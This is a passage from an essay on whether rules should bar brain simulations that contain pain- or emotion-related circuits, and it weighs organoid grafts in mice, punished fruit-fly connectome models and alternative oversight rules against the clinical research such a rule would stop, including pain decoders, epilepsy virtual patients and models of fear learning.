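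The comparison mice, which received no human tissue, are at least as interesting for the exclusion rule. The insula and the cingulate are part of the cortex, so these mice had presumably lost most of both. Pașca told NPR that they moved well and that nobody could tell by looking that half the brain was missing, although they did poorly on memory tasks. In *When sentience becomes a moving target*, Lavazza (2026) reports that they pulled away from heat and touch much as normal mice did.

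Withdrawal can be a reflex, so it doesn't show whether the heat still felt bad. Conditioned place aversion would be a better test, but a mouse with poor memory might fail it even if the heat had been agonising. Lavazza concludes that nobody can assume losing most of the cortex eliminates conscious pain.

The human tissue grafts improved the mice's memory and their interactions with other mice. But Lavazza also cites Nita Farahany and Anil Seth, who noticed that these mice spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either normal mice or mice with no graft. They also reared up less often than normal mice. Researchers usually treat such behaviour as a possible sign of anxiety. If they are right, the anxiety came with tissue that the team had designed to resemble cortex in general, not any emotion circuit. Poor coordination might also explain the behaviour, and neither explanation shows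 that the mice were in distress.

The graft also contained von Economo neurons, which nobody had documented in an organoid in a dish. In the human brain, these large cells occur mainly in the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate, two of the areas on the exclusion list. The presence of one cell type doesn't mean the graft had formed an insula. But a generic piece of cortex, placed in a new environment, developed a feature typical of circuits its makers had not tried to build, which is the kind of surprise premise 3 rules out.

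Outside experts disagree about how much the experiment reveals. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer finds good anatomical evidence that the human cells joined the mouse brain, but no proof that the two work together. Moritz Helmstaedter calls the mice a "highly artificial construct" and thinks nobody can yet tell whether the tissue reproduces human brain properties. Muotri told Cottier that it is hard to separate the human neurons' activity from that of the mouse's own neurons. These doubts make it risky to attribute either the better memory or the possible anxiety to the graft.

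Lavazza worries that sentience in such an animal may change as the graft matures. The mouse might suffer more, keep its capacity to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have experiences so unfamiliar that nobody knows how to interpret them. Any of these changes could lead researchers to underestimate harm. Lavazza therefore wants repeated welfare checks, and agrees with Farahany and Seth that oversight committees should be able to pause or stop a study if the familiar signs of suffering become unreliable. He would also count the harm involved in making the animals. The team killed most of the littermates with a normal cortex so that they wouldn't compete for resources, and any plan to engineer animals that suffer less might require similar killing.

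The team consulted an outside ethics board that included Farahany, and stopped the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, this was before the cells could form a connection that researchers who study human development regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany agrees with the decision but wonders whether we already owe something to an animal that is on its way to consciousness.

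### What a modeller can and cannot copy from these cases

A modeller can leave things out far more precisely than a biologist can. Deleting a gene affects every cell that uses it, a lesion also cuts fibres passing through the area, and organoids grow unintended cell types. In a simulation with labelled neurons, though not in a network fitted to recordings, a modeller can remove only the amygdala, confirm that it is gone, put it back, and run both versions from the same starting point. If the connections are fixed, nothing will grow in to replace it. That would remove two of the main problems with Shriver's proposal, compensation during development and damage to neighbouring functions.

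The result is harder to check in a computational model than in an animal. Zhuo's mice, Sun's mice and the mice without a cortex could all be compared with normal relatives, and their shared evolutionary history makes a mouse's avoidance of a painful place decent evidence that the place felt bad. A model of visual cortex has no behaviour, so if it can suffer at all, it would ordinarily do so without showing it, as Lavazza worries an animal might.

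A simulated mouse with a simulated body could at least take the tests. The modeller could compare its behaviour with that of real mice missing the same circuit, but a close match would not show that the simulation feels what they feel. To learn whether removing the cingulate had made any difference to the simulated mouse itself, the modeller would have to run the same painful test on an intact version, and the exclusion rule forbids building one.

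## Where the line would run, and other rules that could replace it

Premise 4 of the argument for the exclusion rule is that modellers and overseers can define the borders of the excluded brain regions and check whether a model includes those regions. Removing the cingulate cortex from a simulated mouse, for example, is simple only if everyone agrees on its borders, and anatomists do not always agree. Fruit flies have no cingulate cortex, so a border defined for that region would not apply to a model of a fly.

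### Taste in the insula, movement in the cingulate

The exclusion rule allows models of sensory regions and bars models of the insula, yet the insula contains the main cortical area for taste. Evidence from mice suggests that this area processes taste as ordinary sensory information. In 2018 Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University reported that mice with a silenced amygdala could still tell sweet from bitter, but were no longer drawn to sweet or repelled by bitter. The case for allowing a model of the insula's taste cells alone is therefore about as strong as the case for allowing a model of visual cortex.

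The cingulate cortex raises the same problem for movement. Several motor areas lie in a groove along its upper edge, and their cells send fibres directly to the spinal cord. The region's labels are also unreliable. In 2020 Sabrina van Heukelum and colleagues pointed out that Cg1 and Cg2, two common labels in mouse studies, each cross the border between the anterior cingulate and the area behind it. That border may matter for pain, because the pain relief in Juarez-Salinas and colleagues' mice disappeared when the transplanted cells spread from the front of the cingulate to the back.

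A supporter could allow the cells for taste and movement and exclude the rest of each region. That would be sensible, but it sorts cells by what they do, so a region's name would no longer be enough to decide which cells to exclude.

The list also omits some regions that there are strong reasons to include. Nicholas Betley and colleagues found in 2015 that mice avoid flavours and places they experienced while hunger neurons in the hypothalamus were firing. Cells in the habenula, a small structure next to the thalamus, fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and dopamine neurons then go quiet. These habenula cells are the closest equivalent in a mammal's brain to the −10 in the three-room program. Surgeons have caused intense fear by stimulating the periaqueductal grey in awake patients. The rule covers only parts of that structure and of the parabrachial nucleus, and none of the dopamine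 system.

Overseers could add all these regions, but the hypothalamus also controls body temperature and sleep, and losing dopamine neurons causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. A longer list would therefore bar parts that a realistic model of movement needs.

### When a region is a single number

The Virtual Brain is free software that can build coarse whole-brain models, like the digital twins of nearly 7,000 people, in which each region is a single node. A common atlas divides the cortex into 68 regions, ten of which are on the exclusion list: the insula and four parts of the cingulate on each side. In one of the simplest versions, a single equation governs every node:

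change in *S* per second = 0.641 × (1 − *S*) × firing rate − 10 × *S*

*S* represents the fraction of one kind of receptor channel that is open across the region. Firing opens channels, which close over roughly a tenth of a second. The firing rate depends on the region's own *S* and on the *S* of every region connected to it. If the firing rate stays at 3 spikes per second, *S* settles at about 0.16.

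A rule applied literally would bar the insula's node and allow the visual cortex's node, although both do the same arithmetic and differ only in their connections. A node's single number also cannot represent the mixture of pain-specific and less selective cells that Corder and colleagues found in the mouse amygdala. If those cells matter for unpleasantness, the node already omits their contribution.

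An overseer could reasonably exempt such nodes, but would then need a threshold for how detailed a modelled region must be before the rule applies. Without one, a modeller could remove the barred label by merging the insula with a neighbouring frontal region and renaming the result, while hardly changing the model's arithmetic.

### A punished fly

Of the four listed circuits, a fruit fly has only nociceptive pathways. In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) used light to activate different classes of body-sensing neurons in adult flies. Only one class, in the abdomen, made the flies escape quickly and keep avoiding the place. These cells respond to heat above 40 °C and connect most strongly to neurons that run up to the brain.

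Flies also do more than react to injury by reflex. A hungry fly is less likely than a well-fed one to jump away from extreme heat. A headless fly still jumps, but hunger no longer makes a difference, so the brain must be adjusting the response. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria for sentience, and adult flies met six of the eight.

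If flies feel pain, the tissue responsible may have no counterpart on the list. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* describes a study of the fan-shaped body, which is part of the central complex in the middle of the fly's brain. Electric shocks to the legs activated cells there, and stimulating those cells was enough to make flies avoid one arm of a chamber. Birch has compared the central complex of bees to the vertebrate midbrain, which some theories treat as the source of feeling.

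A fly model can easily lack nociceptors, because FlyWire, the wiring map most modellers have used, covers the brain but not the body or nerve cord. Asis (2026) still punished such a model, one with 139,248 neurons, in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. As in a living fly, cells called Kenyon cells represent odours and pass signals to output neurons that favour approach or avoidance. Asis added a learning rule under which dopamine weakens the connections from active Kenyon cells. Since the model had no sensors for pain or shock, Asis took 12 dopamine neurons that signal punishment in real flies and drove them at 100 spikes per second while an odour was present.

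After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to that odour had dropped from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to two other odours changed little. With a second learning rule, a simulated body driven by the model learned and unlearned the aversion in all four cycles. Asis could not test learning from reward, because simulated sugar did not activate the model's reward neurons.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, gave their simulated fly a number they call "valence", the balance between the output neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance. Before training, valence was 1.41 and all 20 simulated flies walked to the source of an odour. After the team repeatedly paired the odour with a punishment signal, valence fell to −0.33 and none of the flies walked to the source. In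 this version of the model, the punishment signal without the odour worked almost as well. After the team turned down an overactive class of connections, only the pairing produced the aversion.

These models have functional valence at most in a limited sense, because people supplied much of the role that valence plays. Minnick and colleagues hand-wrote the rule that turns the body towards or away from the odour according to the valence, and Asis chose when to inject the punishment. Neither simulated fly gets hungry or has anything to lose, and nothing suggests that either feels anything.

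They are still awkward for the exclusion rule. The rule allows Asis's model, unless an inspector reads "nociceptive pathways" broadly enough to include dopamine neurons. Minnick and colleagues' map includes the nerve cord, so it probably contains some of the pathways that Jones and colleagues found. But deleting those pathways would leave the valence signal in place, since the experiments used only odours, approaching objects and an imposed punishment. The rule would also bar a small model of the jump reflex, which a real fly can perform without a head.

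### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, publicly raised the question of a fly model's welfare. Eon is a San Francisco start-up that hopes eventually to emulate human brains. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced a virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal". Andregg added that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that the company takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences and is working to give it a rich environment.

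Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described what the company had built but did not explain the 91%. The brain was the Berkeley group's published model, with about 140,000 very simple neurons. The company added an existing model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body, also already available, with 87 joints. Simulated sugar or dust activated the matching sensory neurons, the brain model ran for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons then triggered turning, walking, grooming or feeding. Controllers previously trained to imitate real flies computed the leg movements.

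The company said it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and it described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour. It also acknowledged that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation promotes brain emulation, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that a body that can already walk can turn almost any signal into a step, which hides the brain model's errors.

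In an experiment called *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained the layers between them until the fly walked. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might do as well as Eon's if attached to the body in the same way. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

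The sphinx does not prove that wiring is irrelevant. One of the paper's reviewers noted that Brunton's team had not tried shuffling the worm's connections, and another noted that worms, like walking flies, need circuits that produce a rhythm. Minnick and colleagues did run the shuffling test on their own model fly, whose brain was linked to its body without training. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources with the real wiring and 18% with shuffled wiring. Eon has not published a comparable test.

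The exclusion rule would probably allow this model, because Eon's account doesn't mention injury sensors and a fly has none of the other circuits on the list. Its maker's concern for its welfare would make no difference. The criticism suggests the concern was premature, but it also means that watching the fly could never have settled the question.

### CyberChild

A size threshold would exempt The Virtual Brain's insula, but it would also exempt CyberChild, a simulated infant with very few neurons. Cotterill (2003) describes its "pain receptors", which respond when the bladder is full, when nobody has changed the diaper, or when milk in the stomach and blood sugar are both low. The simulation follows the known circuitry of the mammalian nervous system, using on-off units to represent groups of neurons. It can hear and feel touch, and it controls muscles for crying, feeding and emptying the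 bladder.

Cotterill built it to look for consciousness, and expected any consciousness to appear as an ability to acquire new reflexes. None had appeared when the paper came out, though he saw no fundamental reason why it could not.

Each region of CyberChild had 21 neurons. In 2009 Anders Lansner's group in Stockholm simulated 22 million neurons, but as a generic patch of cortex with no body or needs. The simulation produced rhythms like those of real cortex. Sandberg has said that CyberChild worries him, and that its many connected regions make it in a sense more meaningful as an organism than some much larger models.

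The exclusion rule handles this pair better than a size threshold would, since it allows the patch of cortex and bars the infant. But it bars the infant partly because of what Cotterill called its bladder receptors. A full bladder is not an injury, and if he had called them "need sensors", an inspector might have found no nociceptive pathway to object to.

### What an inspector could check

Reading the labels is the easiest way to check a model, but it works only if the labels are complete. In a living fly, a pair of large cells called APL keeps the response to odours sparse. The map that Minnick and colleagues used has a label for only one of the two. In their model, the unlabelled cell helps to drive an output neuron that training could not quieten. Deleting the pair by name would have removed only the labelled cell.

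Records of where a fitted network's data came from do not always show what the data contain, as the stripes neuron showed. A modeller could also easily get round them by training a new network on the output of a barred simulation. The new network's records would list only synthetic data and would not mention any animal's amygdala.

An inspector could look for valence in a model's wiring instead of relying on the names of brain regions. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) models the fly's odour-learning circuit with 307 dopamine neurons for reward and 16 for punishment, and gives each output neuron a good or bad value according to which group dominates its input. An inspector could do the same, but only in a brain where researchers already know which dopamine neurons signal reward and which signal punishment. What a model has learned may also barely show in its wiring. After Asis's fly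 had learned to avoid two odours, its approach neurons had lost most of their response to both, yet the 18,674 connections that could change had weakened by only 2.8% on average. Each odour activates fewer than one Kenyon cell in ten, so learning to avoid two of them should leave most of the connections unchanged.

Behaviour is no better as a test. The sphinx shows that a model can walk like a fly without a fly's brain, and an experiment by Minnick and colleagues shows that behaviour can also fail to reveal activity in the brain. They held the valence number at zero and left the rest of the network alone. The fly walked normally, with its leg neurons firing at 99% of their usual rate, but it no longer reached any odour source. An observer would have thought it indifferent, although the cells that normally set the valence were still firing and had only lost their influence on the body.

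Modellers can therefore satisfy any of these checks without removing valence. A better check would be to change a suspect signal and see what else changes in the model, as in the four-step experiment proposed for models of visual cortex. That requires access to the running model and someone who understands it, which is much more than premise 4 seems to imply.

### Silencing the circuits

Silencing leaves the listed circuits in the model, so researchers could still study how those circuits connect to the rest of the brain, which the exclusion rule prevents. If the simulation's cells are labelled, silencing is easy to check because the activity log should show zero for every silenced cell. But changing one line of code can switch the cells back on.

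An inspector would have to check where in the model the block is. Holding the fly's valence at zero blocked only the effect of the Kenyon cells. When Minnick and colleagues instead removed the whole mushroom body, the structure that contains those cells, the fly again reached no sources and walked almost normally. The two interventions look the same from outside, but if the model could feel anything, the first might leave the feeling in place and block only its effect on behaviour, as paralysis does, while the second might remove the feeling, as anaesthesia does.

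Silencing the circuits, like excluding them, could increase distress if they also restrain it, as Roger's case suggests they might. In a network fitted to recordings, a modeller could at most try to subtract the pattern of activity that separates good outcomes from bad ones.

### Barring functions instead of places

A functional rule would bar any model that has functional valence, whichever species or brain region its data came from. It would cover fly brain models, fitted networks and a model that joins a visual cortex to a motor cortex. The rule is consistent with evaluativism, imperativism and the reward theories, which all define valence by what a state represents or does.

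The difficulty is deciding which of Williams's requirements a model must meet to be banned. If the easy ones are enough, the rule bans the three-room program and most of reinforcement learning. If a model must also meet the harder ones, such as trying to change its own states, the rule bans very little, and there is no standard test for those requirements.

A workable version might lie in between. It could bar models in which a negative signal outlasts the event that caused it, affects several kinds of processing, drives learning, and changes with the model's needs. The simulated flies of Asis and of Minnick and colleagues would be allowed because they have no needs, but a fly with simulated hunger might not be.

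### Limiting the states a model is put into

Modellers could instead build whatever circuits they like but limit what happens to the model. They might avoid simulated injury, cap the strength and length of any punishment, and keep a running total:

exposure = strength × duration × number of runs

Asis's main experiment shows how such a total would work. It had four versions of the training, with five runs of each and 30 punishments per run. Those 600 punishments lasted 0.3 seconds each, for a total of 180 seconds of simulated punishment at full strength. The number of runs matters more for software than for animals, because someone can copy a model a million times overnight. The total should also be measured in simulated time, since a model may run faster or slower than a real brain.

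Limiting a model's inputs may not limit its internal activity. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted network, a weak signal from the smell receptors made two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fire, and they kept firing after the signal stopped. A whole-brain model with no body attached might also be in a bad state from the start, if the absence of signals from the lungs registered as suffocation. The cap would therefore have to apply to the model's internal activity, and the overseer would have to know which activity is bad.

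### Reviewing models case by case

The last alternative is the kind of review that Birch suggests for organoids. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Birch said it would be a mistake to outlaw attempts at brain emulation. Birch thinks an emulation is less likely to be sentient than the animal it copies, but could still be a sentience candidate.

Reviewers can consider every theory, including the view that consciousness matters even without valence, but someone has to decide which models they review. Birch points out a similar problem in Metzinger's proposal to ban work that "knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. Few AI researchers believe they are close to creating it, so the ban would cover almost nothing if "knowingly" requires that belief, and much of the AI industry if carelessness is enough.

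Many modellers also work outside any institution that has a review board. Schons notes that a modern laptop can run a model of an insect-sized brain. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. Members of the public soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency, and one commentator worried about torture.

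Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the virtual flies are not conscious. Most of the projects whose code Mineault could find had no full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in the title, which seemed to play a rhythm game, was overtrained on a single song and made little use of visual input. This is reassuring about these flies, but no committee had reviewed them beforehand, and a better model could spread in the same way.

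### How the rules compare

The table sets the exclusion rule beside the four alternatives. If feeling strictly requires a living body, all five are unnecessary for software.

| Rule | Theories it satisfies | Ease of checking | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Those that tie suffering to the listed circuits | Easy if every cell has a correct label; poor for fitted networks and for species without the regions | Sensory and motor models only |
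| Silencing | The same theories, if the block stops the cells themselves | Easy in a labelled simulation, but every run needs checking | Studies of the circuits' structure and of the brain without their activity |
| Barring functions | Those that define valence by its role | Hard; needs experiments on the running model | Most models that only predict recordings; few that learn from punishment and have needs |
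| Limiting states | Those on which suffering depends on particular states, if overseers can recognise them | Fairly easy for time and number of runs; hard for internal states | Nearly everything, in limited amounts |
| Case-by-case review | Potentially all, depending on the reviewers | Depends on modellers coming forward and on the reviewers' expertise | Whatever reviewers judge to be worth the risk |

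These alternatives can be combined. A functional test is too slow to run on every model, but a short questionnaire could identify which models need it. The questionnaire would cover whether a model learns from punishment, has changing needs, and keeps running between experiments. Reviewers could then require researchers to silence the circuits in studies that don't need them and cap exposure in studies that do.

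The remaining group is hobbyists. Very few organisations can afford to map a brain, so the most practical place for a rule may be the licence on the data they release. A licence could require anyone who adds punishment to a model to report it and keep within a limit. This would be hard to enforce and too late for the fly maps that are already public, but it could still cover a complete map of a mouse's brain, which nobody has yet released.

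## Research that the rule would stop

A complete map of a mouse's brain would include the amygdala, the insula and the cingulate cortex. People who study anxiety, chronic pain or epilepsy would want to model those parts first, but the exclusion rule would forbid it. Premise 5 of the argument for the rule is that the research given up matters less than the risk removed. Whether that is true depends mainly on the research that already models pain, emotion and reward, since models of vision would lose almost nothing under the rule.

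### Fear learning in five cells

To study how animals learn fear, researchers play a tone to a rat or mouse and then shock its feet. After one or a few pairings, the animal freezes when it hears the tone alone. This learning happens mainly in the basolateral amygdala. *Basolateral amygdala oscillations enable fear learning in a biophysical model* (Cattani, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) simulates how cells there might learn to associate the tone with the shock.

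Their smallest network has five cells. One excitatory cell responds to the tone. Another, the fear neuron, responds to the shock and drives the fear response. The other three are inhibitory cells of different types, called VIP, SOM and PV after molecules they make. The simulated shock is a stream of about 50 pulses per second into the fear neuron, plus a current into the VIP cell.

The network learns by strengthening the connection from the tone cell to the fear neuron. The connection grows when the tone cell fires just before the fear neuron and shrinks when the fear neuron fires first. The VIP cell fires in bursts that inhibit the other two inhibitory cells, which lets the excitatory cells fire. The PV cell then inhibits the fear neuron more strongly than it inhibits the tone cell, so the tone cell usually fires first and the connection grows.

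Cattani and colleagues ran the network 40 times with different starting states and random noise. In every run, the connection became strong enough for the tone alone to set off the fear neuron. When they removed any one of the three types of inhibitory neuron, learning failed. Training also strengthened a slow rhythm of 2 to 6 cycles per second, as it does in real animals, but only in networks that learned.

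Other groups have built larger models of the same circuit. *Basal forebrain innervation of the amygdala* describes a 1,000-cell model used to study how signals from the basal forebrain affect the amygdala's rhythms. *Computational modeling of fear and stress responses* describes a model that joins the amygdala to the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex, and includes the rise and fall of stress hormones.

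The rule would bar all three because each contains an amygdala. In the five-cell network, the shock only changes the strength of one connection, and the network cannot avoid the shock or be made worse off by it. The rule would therefore remove almost no risk, and researchers would lose a way to work out which types of cell an anxiety treatment should act on.

### Chronic pain in the spinal cord and the cortex

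In 2022 Laura Medlock and colleagues published a simulation of the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord that first receives signals of touch and injury. When they tuned its connections to match recordings, very different sets of connection strengths produced the same output, which may help explain why the same nerve damage affects people differently. The rule bars this model because the dorsal horn is part of a nociceptive pathway, although hardly anyone thinks a spinal cord can suffer by itself.

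Much of the recent progress on chronic pain has come from decoders, which use brain activity to estimate how much pain someone is in. Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023), in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, implanted electrodes in four patients with severe nerve pain that no treatment had relieved. The electrodes recorded from the anterior cingulate and from the orbitofrontal cortex, which the exclusion rule doesn't list. Over periods of 78 to 184 days, the patients rated their pain several times a day and recorded their brain activity each time.

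The decoder measures the power of the brain's rhythms in several frequency bands and adds them up with different weights:

pain score = (weight 1 × power 1) + (weight 2 × power 2) + …

A high score means that the patient's pain is probably above its usual level. The team tested the decoders using AUC, the chance that a decoder gives a randomly chosen high-pain recording a higher score than a randomly chosen low-pain one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best decoders for the four patients reached 0.67 to 0.85. They were poor at predicting the exact number a patient would report.

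Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain were enough to decode its intensity in all four patients. Two of the patients also rated unpleasantness, and the cingulate was the best single region for decoding it, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.84. Under a strict exclusion rule, researchers could therefore still track how strong a patient's pain was, but they would be worse at tracking how much it bothered the patient.

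The same group has since used decoders to treat pain. In *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, they placed temporary electrodes in six patients for ten days to find where stimulation brought relief. Five improved enough to receive permanent implants, which turned the stimulation up or down according to each patient's pain signals. In a double-blind comparison, this worked better than sham stimulation, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years. Lindell reports in *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* that pain intensity fell by half on average and that patients took 18% more steps, compared with 1% after sham stimulation. Two patients had serious complications from the surgery.

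Surgeons tested the cingulate, the insula and the periaqueductal grey, among other places. They implant the permanent electrodes weeks after removing the temporary ones, so the approach would fail if the signals changed in between. Leriche, Wozny and colleagues checked 17 sites in five patients and found that the main rhythm at every site was within one cycle per second of its earlier frequency (*Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, 2026).

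Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon on the team, told the Oman Observer (*Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise*) that they were building "computational models of how those parts of the brain work". Taken literally, the rule bars any such model that uses data from the cingulate or the insula, because its parameters come from a barred region. The rule is unclear about decoders of orbitofrontal cortex, since that region is neither on the barred list nor sensory or motor. No theory of valence gives much reason to worry about a decoder, which is a weighted sum of a few measurements, so an overseer would have to exempt decoders for the rule to make sense.

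### Planning epilepsy surgery

About a third of people with epilepsy have seizures despite medication. Surgeons can try to remove the tissue where the seizures begin, but 40% to 50% of these operations fail, often because doctors misjudged where that tissue was.

A model called the virtual epileptic patient is meant to help doctors decide which parts of an epilepsy patient's brain to remove. According to *Virtual brain twins*, it divides the patient's brain into 162 regions and connects them using the patient's own MRI scans. Each region has a setting for how excitable it is and equations that can produce a seizure. If the setting is above a threshold, the region can start a seizure on its own. The computer searches for the settings that best reproduce the seizures doctors have recorded with electrodes inside the patient's brain, and the most excitable regions become candidates for removal.

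Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, summarise an earlier comparison with 25 patients who had already had surgery. In patients whose seizures had stopped, 2.8% of the regions the model flagged lay outside the tissue that surgeons had removed, compared with 40.7% in the other patients. This difference would be expected if the model had found seizure-producing tissue that the surgeons left behind, but a comparison after the fact can't show that removing it would have helped.

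Dollomaja and colleagues also released 30 virtual patients for other researchers to test their methods on. Each virtual patient's simulated seizures resembled the real recordings more closely than simulations using another patient's settings. Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues (2025) then described a finer version, with 20,284 points on the surface of the cortex, in *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*. It can simulate electrical stimulation, including from outside the skull. Stimulating from outside might one day mean that some patients don't need implanted electrodes.

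A clinical trial of the virtual epileptic patient includes 356 people. EBRAINS, the European research organisation that supports this work, reports in *EPINOV Clinical Trial* that the evaluation phase should end by late 2026, with the main analysis to follow. In one case from the project, according to the model, removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures. The commercial version will need further validation before hospitals can use it.

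The rule bars these models because they include the insula, the cingulate and the amygdala. Exempting only patients whose seizures start outside these regions would not help much. *Functional Segregation of Epileptogenicity within the Human Amygdala* (Feys, Makhalova and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, the most common kind in adults. In 36 of them, the amygdala was part of the tissue that generated seizures. The insula was the most seizure-prone region outside the temporal lobe.

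Two other studies covered patients with electrodes in the insula. Seizures began there in ten of the 50 patients in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, and in eight of the 20 in *Connectome-based disentangling of epilepsy networks from insular stereoelectroencephalographic leads*. Surgeons operated on six of those eight, and five became completely free of seizures. These proportions of insular seizures are higher than among people with epilepsy in general, because doctors tend to put electrodes where they suspect a problem.

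Deleting the barred regions from a patient's model could be worse than having no model. If a seizure starts in the amygdala and the model leaves it out, the analysis will place the seizure's origin in whichever remaining region best fits the recordings, perhaps the neighboring hippocampus. A surgeon who trusted the result might remove healthy tissue. Keeping the amygdala in the model but silencing it would cause the same error, since the doctors need to explain its activity.

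Premise 5 fails most clearly here. The research could help identifiable patients facing brain surgery, while the supposed victim is a model of 162 brain regions, each described by a few equations.

### Depression

Closed-loop stimulation may also help with severe depression. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes a patient whose symptoms worsened as fast electrical activity in the amygdala increased. Researchers implanted a device that stimulated the area in and around the ventral striatum when it detected this activity. The patient's depression lifted rapidly and did not return.

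The evidence is still thin. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review from January 2025, found only five studies, each with one to five patients. Two were on obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the others were on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating.

A related approach stimulates part of the cingulate continuously and uses a model to judge how the patient is doing. In 2023 Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues treated ten people whose depression had resisted other treatments. After 24 weeks, nine had improved substantially. The team trained a network on cingulate recordings from six of the patients to tell whether a patient was ill or had recovered. This could help doctors decide whether a patient having a bad week needs more stimulation.

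If an overseer takes the ban literally, it covers both the amygdala detector and the cingulate network. Researchers could look for signals in permitted regions instead, but they record from the amygdala and the cingulate because these regions have been informative about mood.

### Dopamine and addiction

Some of the most influential models of addiction contain no brain regions at all. In 2004 David Redish proposed one based on the reward prediction error. With an ordinary reward, this error shrinks to zero as the learner's forecast improves. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish gave the error a floor that learning can't remove. For a single reward with nothing after it, the rule is

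error = the larger of (reward + drug effect − value) and (drug effect)

Suppose that food and a drug both bring a reward of 10, that the drug effect is 2, and that the learner corrects its stored value by half of each error:

| Number of rewards | Value of food | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 27.5 |

The value of food settles at 10, while the value of the drug rises by 1 with every dose, without limit. The learner eventually prefers the drug to anything else, however small the reward from taking it.

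Redish's model also predicted that a rat that already knows a tone means cocaine would still learn about a light added to the tone, because the error never reaches zero. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the rats learned little about the light, just as they would with food. The simple version of the theory is wrong, at least for cocaine in that experiment.

The exclusion rule doesn't apply to Redish's model, because the model takes neither its structure nor its parameters from a particular nervous system. A detailed simulation of dopamine cells would be harder to classify, because the dopamine system is not on the exclusion list but is not simply sensory or motor either.

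The rule clearly bars models of how addiction interacts with fear. Alcohol problems and stress-related illness often occur together, and *Mechanisms of alcohol influence on fear conditioning* (Lonnberg, Logrip and Kuznetsov, 2025) studies the link with a model of amygdala circuits. The model represents alcohol's effects as changes to connections inside the amygdala that are known from experiments, and the study compares a single exposure with repeated ones.

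### Lasting aggression in the hypothalamus

When a male mouse meets another male in his cage, he usually sniffs the intruder, may mount him to assert dominance, and then attacks. Cells in part of the hypothalamus control this behaviour, but very few of them fire only during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) asked whether the cells might control it as a group.

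They fitted a model to recordings from six mice. It summarises the activity of all the recorded cells in seven or eight numbers and learns equations for how those numbers change over time. In most systems of this kind, a number that has been pushed up soon falls back:

signal after *t* seconds = starting signal × e^(−*t* ÷ τ)

The time constant τ is how long the signal takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level. When τ is 5 seconds, almost nothing is left after half a minute. In the mice, one number had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, so about three-quarters or more would remain after the same time.

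On a scale from 0 to 1, this slow number averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed, 0.66 while they mounted and 0.82 while they attacked. It stayed high between attacks and took tens of seconds to fall after the experimenters removed the intruder. Mice with longer time constants were more aggressive. Nair and colleagues suggest that the number represents how aggressive the animal is at that moment, whatever it is doing.

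A model fitted to recordings can't show whether the cells sustain this state themselves or reflect a signal from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by using light to activate selected cells in living mice. When they activated cells that contribute to the slow number, the added activity persisted and built up with repeated pulses, whereas the network soon returned to its previous state after they activated other cells.

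The rule leaves these models in doubt because the hypothalamus is not on the exclusion list but is not a sensory or motor region in the ordinary sense either. This is odd, given that the rule bans the five-cell network. The hypothalamus model represents a state that outlasts its cause, gradually grows stronger and affects several kinds of behaviour, and all three features appear in accounts of functional valence. It is unclear whether the state is good or bad for the mouse, since some male mice will press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker rival.

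### Inferring the brain's reward functions

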